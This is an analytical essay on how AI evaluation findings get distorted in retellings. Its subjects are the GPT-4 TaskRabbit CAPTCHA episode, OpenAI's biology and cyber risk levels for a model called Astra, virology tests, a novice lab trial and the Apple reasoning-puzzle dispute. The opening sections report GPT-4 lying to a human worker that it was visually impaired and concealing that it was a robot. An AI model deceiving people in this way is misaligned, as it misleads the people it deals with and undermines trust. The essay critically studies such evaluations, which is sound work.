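Other outlets dropped details of the test. Futurism's *No, I’m not a robot* called the episode "a terrifying example of an algorithm being able to escape human control" and left out the finding that GPT-4 had failed at the larger task. Boing Boing (2023) kept the word "prototype" but wrote of a model that "wanted to get into the website". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Impersonated a Blind Person to Fool a Taskrabbit* named OpenAI as the tester and ChatGPT as the model. The full heading of Gizmodo's *Can* is "Can: Lie to trick humans", which presents one exchange as a standing ability. These versions fit Fleck's description of popular accounts as simple, vivid and lacking detail.

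The phrase "when prompted to reason out loud" was also misread. In the transcript, GPT-4 writes out its reasoning at many points because the harness worked that way. Futurism mistook the model's words for the researchers' instructions and reported that the prompt had told GPT-4 to make up an excuse. If that were true, the model would have been obeying humans, not escaping their control. On the second Gizmodo page, GPT-4 gives its reasoning when "[a]sked to explain", as though the explanation came afterwards.

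The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has an entry for the episode dated 15 March 2023. Its one-sentence description omits the human help. One copy of the entry lists the episode under fraud and manipulation, and another lists it under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", even though the transcript shows researchers choosing the goal.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2024) brought the story to a much larger audience in *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, a New York Times essay of 4 September. He wrote that the test was to overcome CAPTCHA puzzles, and that GPT-4 could not solve them, so it "went on the online hiring site TaskRabbit". This changes the assignment, so that hiring a person now looks like the model's own way around an obstacle.

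Harari also left out the end of GPT-4's reply as given in the system card, "That's why I need the 2captcha service", which was the only trace of the real assignment. He mentioned that GPT-4 reasoned out loud, but presented this as something the experimenters asked for at that moment. He concluded that GPT-4 has the equivalent of a "theory of mind", meaning a grasp of what other people think and feel.

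According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Harari repeated the story that autumn on the television shows Morning Joe and The Daily Show. On Morning Joe he concluded that GPT-4 is "able to manipulate people". At Davos in January 2026 he told an audience of business and political leaders that "AIs have already learned how to lie". He may have had other tests in mind by then, but the passage Quanta Magazine quotes names no model or test. His statement is a class-level claim, a conclusion about AI in general drawn from tests of particular models.

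### Whether the corrections travelled

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, reconstructed the episode. According to *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, a personal newsletter post, she worked from ARC's first report on the test and pointed out how much human support GPT-4 had received. The post starts from Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley*, which briefly describes the episode as perhaps the "most frightening" result and does not mention any help. The post also quotes a TIME article that did mention the researchers' hint, so the correction had reached at least one large publication.

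Corrections introduced errors too. *Modern-day Ghost Stories* says ARC's staff directed GPT-4 to log in to the new account, but in the transcript GPT-4 itself proposes checking that the account works.

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine compared Harari's versions with the transcript. Four days after publication, it corrected its own account of how people had guided the model. The corrected text still says that researchers stepped in because the AI "forgot what it was doing", but GPT-4 did have a plan, which was useless. The essay also leaves out ARC's finding that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at autonomous replication, which would have been one of its best arguments. It suggests that companies publish such stories as free advertising. OpenAI's omissions did make GPT-4 look more resourceful than it was, but a company that wanted only to advertise would hardly have printed ARC's finding next to the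 story.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes the most context of the retellings. It gives the striking version first, then ARC's negative conclusion and the "heavy human scaffolding" behind the run. It still says the incident "proved" the model's competence at social manipulation.

### Who deceived the worker

The transcript shows that the critics are right about autonomy, because people suggested both hiring someone and going back to the worker for help. It is less clear whether the deception should be attributed to the model. Crooked Timber's *Half-Baked Thoughts On Whether We Should Fear AI* (2023) accepts that GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired to trick the worker, but questions the alarm that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of catastrophe from AI, expressed about the episode in a video. Quanta Magazine plays down the lie, arguing that a language model produces plausible text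 and that the internet is full of accounts of the trouble CAPTCHAs give people with poor sight. A vision impairment is a likely explanation for a customer named Mary Brown to give when she can't solve one.

The prompt lends this some support. It gave GPT-4 a fake name, so the model was already playing a person, and it stated that GPT-4 could not process images, which resembles the excuse GPT-4 gave. But explaining where the lie came from does not make it any less false. No researcher told GPT-4 to deny being a robot or suggested what to say, and just before replying, GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should conceal being one. Whether or not the model had an intention in the human sense, it produced a fitting lie without being told to lie, in at least one configuration. The researchers' help with browsing and the login does not undermine that narrower result.

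It is less clear how much the lie accomplished. The transcript shows only that the worker carried on, although Harari wrote that the lie "duped" them. The worker had already solved one CAPTCHA for the customer, expected payment, and may not have cared who was asking. Nobody tested whether the worker would have refused after a truthful answer.

The run also doesn't show how often GPT-4 would lie in this situation, because OpenAI chose the example and did not report how many other attempts there were. Estimating the rate would have required asking the model the worker's question many times, with and without the fake name, and counting how often it lied.

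## Risk levels in biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI published its first scale for rating dangerous capabilities in December 2023, nine months after it told the TaskRabbit story in March. The scale is part of its Preparedness Framework, a policy that defines levels of capability and requires stronger safeguards at higher ones. Two of the levels are relevant here, High and the one above it, Critical.

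A risk level reduces many test results to one word, so readers see almost none of the conditions behind it. OpenAI has written that a model "reaches" a level, that OpenAI "cannot rule out" a level, and that it is "treating" a model as High. It claims that the model has the dangerous capability only when it writes "reaches".

### From test scores to a level

A model meets OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. Testing that directly would mean helping novices make weapons, so OpenAI tests for skills that novices usually lack. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI assumes that laboratory work is one of the main obstacles, especially the tacit knowledge it requires, which people gain through practice and seldom write down. OpenAI uses four written tests and compares the model's score on each with an "indicative threshold"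 based on human experts.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI instead scores the experts' most common answer to each question, which gives a higher threshold. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the 80th-percentile expert scored 63% on the tacit knowledge test, almost exactly Astra's unadjusted score.

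Astra passed three tests once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", adding that laboratory studies might change this. But in the opening summary of the same chapter, OpenAI wrote that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry, without mentioning that the classification was precautionary.

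Treating a model as High can be the right decision even if the model is probably not dangerous. Let $p$ be the probability that it meets the threshold, $C$ the burden of safeguards it doesn't need, and $L$ the harm from releasing a dangerous model without them. Precaution is worthwhile when $pL > C$, so if $L$ is 50 times $C$, it is worthwhile whenever $p$ is above 2%. "Cannot rule out" is also compatible with a low probability, because it means only that the tests so far have not excluded the capability.

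### Models treated as High

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small gains together might put a model over it.

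ChatGPT agent's test results had not risen sharply over those of earlier models. On virology questions, it scored no higher than they had, even in a "helpful-only" version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests. It was better at finding errors in protocols, but remained below the median expert. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly speed up the work of people with laboratory experience. They also found that it gave incorrect details that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

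News reports differed in how much of this they kept. Fortune (2025) reported that the rating was precautionary and quoted an OpenAI researcher who said the company could not "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice. Semafor headlined its article *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), but wrote in the first sentence that the model "might" raise the risk. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* opens by reporting that OpenAI had "officially classified" the agent as "a high bio-risk tool".

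That last wording also turns a level of capability into a level of risk. The High level describes what a model might be able to do before anyone adds safeguards, and OpenAI added extra safeguards because it treated ChatGPT agent as High. The product could therefore have been safer than a less capable predecessor with weaker protection. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, kept the qualifier in *Risky Business*, which praised OpenAI for choosing the High classification "even without definitive evidence of risk".

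OpenAI reused its precautionary sentence almost word for word for the reasoning version of GPT-5. In February 2026 it extended the approach to cybersecurity, treating its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Some later descriptions were firmer. OpenAI's August post *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described previous models as having been "assessed at" the High threshold, which sounds like the result of a measurement. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* presented the February rating, which was a warning about misuse, as an achievement in "cyber defense capabilities".

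### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Hardened targets have extra protection against attack.

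On 7 August 2026, after a few days of preliminary tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level of cybersecurity capability for Astra, which it had not yet released. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, it had more evidence and wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold".

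Here OpenAI's claim itself changed, so a report from early August and one from September could differ without either losing context. This is close to what Jing calls a warranted elevation, because OpenAI offered new material and some outside testing with its stronger claim.

Part of the evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript in web browsers, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from the following year and exploited that one instead. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra scored 39% on it, according to OpenAI's launch post. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

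The more direct evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, along with standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas, a much stricter rule than the TaskRabbit researchers had followed. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. In a separate test, it took up to 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

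An outside company, Irregular, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These results may be compatible with OpenAI's, because the targets differed, "hardened" and "fully hardened" may mean different things, and Irregular tested without public internet access. Both sets of results together strongly support the claim that Astra can break into some well-protected software by itself. The claim about "many" critical systems depends more on OpenAI's judgement, and outsiders can't easily check it because OpenAI withheld the product names to protect users whose software might still have the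 flaws.

The August reports mostly kept the uncertainty, perhaps because it was itself newsworthy. SiliconANGLE included "may" in its headline, *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026), and Tarre explained in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026) that OpenAI could not rule out the critical level.

In September, the qualifier at issue was a different one, "with the right tools and access", which begins OpenAI's plain-language version of the claim. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) kept this condition and attributed the claim to OpenAI. The headline of a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT's *Preparing for Impact* (2026), omits the condition and states that OpenAI "confirms" Astra can find unknown flaws automatically. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi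 called Astra "the first artificial intelligence model" to reach Critical under OpenAI's framework, where OpenAI had written "our first model". The two are nearly equivalent, since OpenAI uses the framework to rate its own models, but Mathrubhumi's wording suggests a first for the whole industry.

### A written test for virologists

A working attack on a browser is most of what a cyberattack requires, but a correct answer about a laboratory procedure is only a small part of what it takes to make a weapon. The virology questions in OpenAI's table come from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025 with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

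PhD-level virologists, including doctoral candidates, wrote and reviewed the test's 322 questions. Each describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. Test-takers get credit for a question only if they select every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virology experts who took the test averaged 22.1%, while Astra scored 55.8%.

All-or-nothing marking makes the experts seem less accurate than they are and exaggerates the gap between them and the model. Suppose every question had six statements, and an expert judged each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. That expert would score $0.78^6 \approx 23\%$, which is about the experts' real average. A model that judged each statement correctly 91% of the time would score about 57%. The model's score would be more than double the expert's, although its accuracy on single statements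 would be only 13 percentage points higher.

The human score also depends on the version of the test. In the ChatGPT agent report, OpenAI used 350 virology questions from SecureBio and gave the average human score as 40%. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored higher. The change to 22.1% is most likely due to different questions or stricter marking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the 107 questions without images, out of a total it gives as 279. Experts averaged 21.1% on that subset, and the report warns against reading Beam's result as a score on the full test.

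"The model outscored virologists on VCT" can easily become "AI can help make a bioweapon", which the test doesn't show. VCT excludes explicitly hazardous material, and the Beam report describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Test-takers don't have to obtain materials, keep cells alive or notice that an experiment is going wrong. Experts also wrote the questions in technical language, and a novice might not know what to ask. A high score is a reason to investigate whether a model could help a novice, but it isn't evidence enough to conclude that it could.

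A record score on VCT doesn't establish that a model is better at biology in general. SecureBio found that Astra had the highest VCT score it had seen, but Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about dangerous human pathogens, and 6 points worse on a test of rare biological expertise.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested directly whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

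The five tasks covered the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked with adeno-associated virus, which researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, as did five in the internet group (6.6%).

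The difference between the groups is about one person, and chance could easily explain it. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The trial had much less statistical power than planned because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated afterwards that if AI doubled the odds of success, a trial this size would have about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

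After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is about 86%. More people in the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and the group succeeded at the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

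The trial did not find a difference, but it was too small to rule one out, so "AI gives no help" is a misreading. "AI makes novices 40% more likely to make a virus" would also be wrong, because that estimate came from an analysis chosen after the fact, its interval includes the possibility of no effect, and it applies to single tasks. For the core sequence, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A ratio of 1.32 would raise a success rate of 6.6% to just under 9%.

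The paper's abstract also slightly overstates the result. It concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures, but an interval that reaches 2.62 can't rule out a substantial increase.

The trial's conditions matter to anyone applying its results now. It used mid-2025 models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, although GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image. Models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case, or what novices could do with better software built around the models. But the trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied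 the equipment and materials and simplified some tasks.

The models were chosen partly because they scored well on the VCT, a written test, but novices got only modest or uncertain help from them. This is good evidence that VCT scores overstate what an untrained person can get out of a model. It is still unknown how much they overstate it for a determined person with some training.

### Passing and failing

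*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) summarises an earlier argument by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe with respect to that danger, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may need to be able to answer biology questions to guide a novice to a weapon, but that ability is not enough. Righetti recommended starting from a result that would convince policymakers and working backwards to a practical test. His hypothetical example was a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make bioweapons.

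This is compatible with Collins's view that success is easier to interpret than failure, because the two address different questions. Collins was asking whether a result reveals an ability, which a pass usually does, while Righetti was asking whether the ability amounts to a danger. Lacking a necessary ability is evidence against danger, but Righetti's reassurance holds only if a failed test shows that the model lacks the ability, and poor elicitation can make a model fail even when it has it.

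Suppose that before the test a model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it, that a model without it always fails, and that a model with it passes with probability $e$, which depends on how good the elicitation is. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{1-e}{2-e}$$

With excellent elicitation ($e = 0.95$), this is about 5%. At $e = 0.5$, it is 33%, which is little reassurance about a severe danger.

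In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta says that a coding model it tested before releasing the weights did no better overall than three other open models. The model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges and broke into none of 10 practice machines. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks, but the summary at the top of the report states more firmly that the model "does not pose additional frontier risks".

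Meta tried different prompts and allowed ten attempts at each challenge to elicit the models' best performance. But it gave the models only basic tools, and it did not retrain its own model to remove refusals or improve its hacking, which anyone who downloads the weights can do. Meta acknowledged both limits. The comparison with the other models may still hold, since all four took the same tests, but the low scores are weak evidence of what Meta's model could do if someone retrained it for attacks.

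A model's failure on one test is also reassuring only if causing the harm requires the ability that the test measures. Astra fell short on finding errors in published protocols, but OpenAI still treated it as High. That makes sense if a novice could find such errors in some other way, or if the test only roughly measures the underlying skill.

### Tests without safeguards

Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so developers often measure capability with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI put Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench at the top of its launch post and gave the test conditions only further down, as it did with the ARC-AGI-3 score. OpenAI had run the hacking tests "without production safeguards", and the released version would refuse to write even a demonstration attack.

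The name "GPT-6 Astra" covers a model without safeguards, the product that most customers get, and a less restricted version for approved security researchers. "Astra can write working attacks" is true of the model OpenAI tested, but a subscriber who asks for one should normally get a refusal. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* made this distinction, reporting that OpenAI had blocked the creation of exploits for now. But its next point lists the 100% result without mentioning that OpenAI had removed the safeguards to get it.

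Testing without safeguards is still the right way to set a capability level, because people may get round the safeguards and the model might take harmful actions that nobody asked for, including inside the company before release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round safeguards, so some got through the model's own refusals. To estimate the risk from the released product, a reader would need to know both what the model can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards work. Hong and colleagues also had the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) turned off, so those filters can't explain why AI helped their novices so little.

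A tester who leaves refusals in has to decide how to score them. OpenAI counts them as correct to get a cautious upper limit, but under that rule a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused more often than earlier models, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its biology scores to the safety training behind these refusals. A reader who saw only the adjusted scores could mistake more frequent refusals for greater capability. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of its calculation. That method would give Astra about 86% on the tacit-knowledge test, still above the 80% threshold.

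## Reports that AI cannot do something

Reports of AI failures lose their context as easily as reports of successes. In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers. They asked the March and June versions of the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime, with instructions to think step by step and then answer yes or no. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people concluded that GPT-4 was deteriorating.

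But all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100% and one that always answered no would have scored zero, although neither could identify primes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, replied that there was no evidence of lost capability. They said that GPT-4 now responded differently to certain prompts, and that users needed slightly different ones to bring the capability out. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version usually called them prime, while the June version usually said they were not.

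Chen and colleagues later added non-primes to their test. The March version scored 84% on the mixed set, which suggests that it was doing more than guessing, and the June version scored 51%, about the same as chance. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to write out its working when asked. That change was a problem for anyone whose software relied on the old prompt, but it didn't show that the June version could no longer do the working.

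### Apple's four puzzles

A much larger dispute of this kind began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), in which Apple researchers tested reasoning models. They used puzzles instead of mathematics exams to avoid contamination and to increase the difficulty one step at a time without changing a puzzle's rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves needed | Where accuracy fell to about zero |
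|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of $n$ disks to another of three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ | 8 or 9 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a line with one empty space | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ | about 4 of each colour |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | grows roughly in line with $n$ | 3 pairs |
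| Blocks World | Rearrange $n$ blocks from two stacks into one | grows roughly in line with $n$ | by 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, comparing them with versions that do not reason before answering. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had to write out every move without running any code. It had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked the moves, and an attempt failed if any move was illegal.

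The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain puzzle size both kinds failed almost every time. Near that point the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a solution algorithm made little difference.

The abstract by Shojaee and colleagues reports "a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities". In the conclusion, they write that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" and acknowledge that the puzzles cover only "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". The "may" and the stated limitation do qualify the claim, but the title includes neither, and "current approaches" covers far more than the few models they tested.

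### Did the models run out of room?

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote the short paper, which argued that the experiment was at fault, partly because the list of moves for a tall tower was too long for the models to write.

Lawsen's own corrected figures show that the token limit can't explain the collapse. At 10 tokens per move, the 4,095 moves required for 12 disks fit within a limit of 64,000 tokens. Eight disks require 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. The objection holds for the tallest towers in the original experiment, and Shojaee and colleagues removed all towers with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper.

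Lawsen kept the conclusion and proposed a different mechanism, in which models stop early because they estimate that the answer would be too long. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, provides some evidence for this. It describes a partial reproduction in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its behaviour from 9 disks upwards. The model wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed wrong moves without working them out. That would explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the largest puzzles.

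It explains less about the failures with 8 disks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved fewer than 80% of 7-disk puzzles and almost none with 8 disks, one fewer than when the post's author saw it give up. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with 8 disks typically came after only 40 or 50 of the 255 moves required.

Occasional errors could also add up. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of writing $L$ moves without a mistake is $p^L$. With $p = 0.99$, that chance is 73% for 5 disks, 28% for 7 and 8% for 8. A model with the same reliability on every move would therefore seem to collapse as disks were added, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

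DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of 8-disk puzzles, so a constant error rate would predict about 3% at 9 disks and may explain most of its collapse there. Claude solved 80% of 7-disk puzzles but almost none with 8 disks, where a constant error rate would predict about $0.8^2 = 64\%$. Something else must have made the longer puzzle harder for Claude.

### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's strongest objection was about River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three people, but the Apple researchers had included such cases and counted the models as failing them.

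They dropped those sizes from the revised paper, explaining that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, where a boat for four becomes the best choice. They do not mention that the original puzzles were unsolvable, but they point out that most of the models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves. The objection was therefore correct about the largest puzzles but did not explain the collapse.

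In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, and it did much better. It had little trouble with two-seat boats, which Apple had used for three pairs, and it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-seat boat. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat.

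The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. That takes 197 crossings but hardly any planning. With five pairs and three seats, very few sequences work, and the model has to find one of them. The length of an answer is a poor measure of how hard it is to find, though Shojaee and colleagues used it to describe how hard a puzzle was.

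Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt specified the *minimum* sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is computationally much harder than finding a valid one. The revised paper prints the prompt without that word.

### Writing the moves or writing the program

The remaining objection was that the models had to write out every move. Lawsen instead asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would print the 15-disk solution, which has 32,767 moves. Lawsen reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials for a firm estimate and gives no success rate.

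Shojaee and colleagues reply that this tests something else. The program is a standard exercise that models have probably seen many times in training, so writing it shows little about whether they can reason through the puzzle. They compare it to a student wanting to use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. The Alignment Forum post's author, by contrast, doubts he could write 1,023 moves without a mistake and would write a script instead, as the models did.

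Both sides are right about what they measured. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a tall Tower of Hanoi with a code interpreter, but not by writing out the moves itself. Which result matters depends on whether the reader wants to know if the model can get the puzzle solved or if it can follow a long procedure without mistakes.

The Apple experiment with the supplied algorithm bears on the second question. For Tower of Hanoi, it is good evidence of a weakness, because the model had a complete procedure and still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. For Checker Jumping, the evidence is weaker than Shojaee and colleagues suggest. They describe the task as "requiring only execution", but the algorithm in their appendix is a search that tries each possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model following it would still have had to find the solution, possibly after many more steps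 than the solution contains.

### Two replications of Tower of Hanoi

Other researchers removed some of the suspected obstacles one at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves per prompt, so that no single answer was long. It still failed consistently with about 8 or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with trouble starting at 4 disks. The pair usually made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

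In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Su, Marques and colleagues repeated the original test with up to 8 disks and found the same collapse, even though no answer was cut off. They then let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, without their reasoning modes, make one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and showed the new position. The models no longer had to keep track of the disks, yet they failed on puzzles with fewer disks than before, often by returning to positions they had already visited. Each result comes from a single run.

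These experiments make it hard to blame output length for the failures at 8 disks. Accumulated small errors remain a possible explanation, because a puzzle split into short prompts still requires 255 correct moves. The experiments also don't show a barrier for reasoning models in general, since they cover only one puzzle and models from 2025.

### From collapse to "puzzles a child can do"

Most readers who heard about the result were not told about the disks or the rule against code. Marcus's column in the Guardian was headlined "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". The Wall Street Journal presented an experiment on four puzzles as a forecast in its headline, "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon".

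Like the bar exam percentile, the Guardian headline is missing a comparison group. In his longer post, Marcus writes that a bright and patient seven-year-old can do Tower of Hanoi with practice, but he doesn't say with how many disks. Claude's accuracy was close to perfect with 5. Marcus concedes that many people make mistakes with 8, and answers that artificial general intelligence should be as reliable as a computer, which is a reasonable standard but a different one from a child's performance.

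Marcus gives Claude's results for 7 and 8 disks, and his title ends in a question mark, but he also writes that language models "cannot reliably solve Hanoi" without specifying the number of disks. Some of the more forceful wording came from Mirzadeh at Apple, who told him that the argument was not that people have no limits, but that the models' "process is not logical and intelligent", a stronger claim than any in the paper's conclusion.

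Critics also stated the paper's claim more strongly than the paper did. The Alignment Forum post attributes to the researchers the view that language models cannot "reason" because of "fundamental limitations". The researchers had mentioned limitations in several places, but had said only that there "may" be barriers to reasoning in general. Lawsen's title suggests that the collapse itself was an illusion, but the replications found it again.

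### The same puzzles in 2026

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, three of which came from the Apple study. The models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the Apple study had also tested. As in that study, the models had to give the full answer without code.

| Puzzle | Result |
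|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All six models solved the two easiest levels. At level 4, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded |
| Checker Jumping | Several models failed from level 2. GPT-5 Pro lasted longest |
| River Crossing | GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained stable throughout. The others often failed from level 2 |

The best models had therefore largely overcome the puzzle on which the models Apple tested had done worst, but most of them still failed Tower of Hanoi at some size. The models' ranking also changed from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro had the best overall results, with about 80% of its answers correct, but failed a Tower of Hanoi level that DeepSeek V3.2 solved. It would be hard to infer a single threshold for "reasoning" from these results.

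Utsho and colleagues conclude that current reasoning models rely on "brittle, heuristic reasoning strategies". They argue in part that real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually, so a sudden drop points to pattern matching. But under the formula they give, $p^L$, a small, constant error rate also produces a steep drop as disks are added.

Their scoring has the same problem that Lawsen raised. They count an answer as a "collapse" when the model fails to give a complete, readable solution within its token budget, and they did not raise the budget for harder puzzles. A model that ran out of tokens would therefore be scored the same as one whose reasoning failed. The study also predates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether the newest models have the same limits.

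### The elicitation gap

In each of these disputes, a model failed in one configuration and someone then looked for another in which it succeeded. No tester can try every configuration, so how much a failure shows depends on how many the tester tried and how likely they were to work, which a reader can't judge from the score. This is the experimenters' regress in practice. The claim that GPT-4 can no longer recognise primes rested on one prompt. Apple tested more configurations before reporting that reasoning models collapse at 9 disks, including supplying the algorithm and removing the randomness from the model's choice of words.

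The size of the elicitation gap varies, and a tester who has just missed a capability is badly placed to estimate it. In 2024 METR compared two ways of improving agents built on GPT-4. Its own work on prompts and tools produced a modest gain that could have been due to chance. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 between versions produced a much larger gain, comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. An outside team can therefore work hard, raise the score only slightly, and still be far below what the developer could get from the same underlying model.

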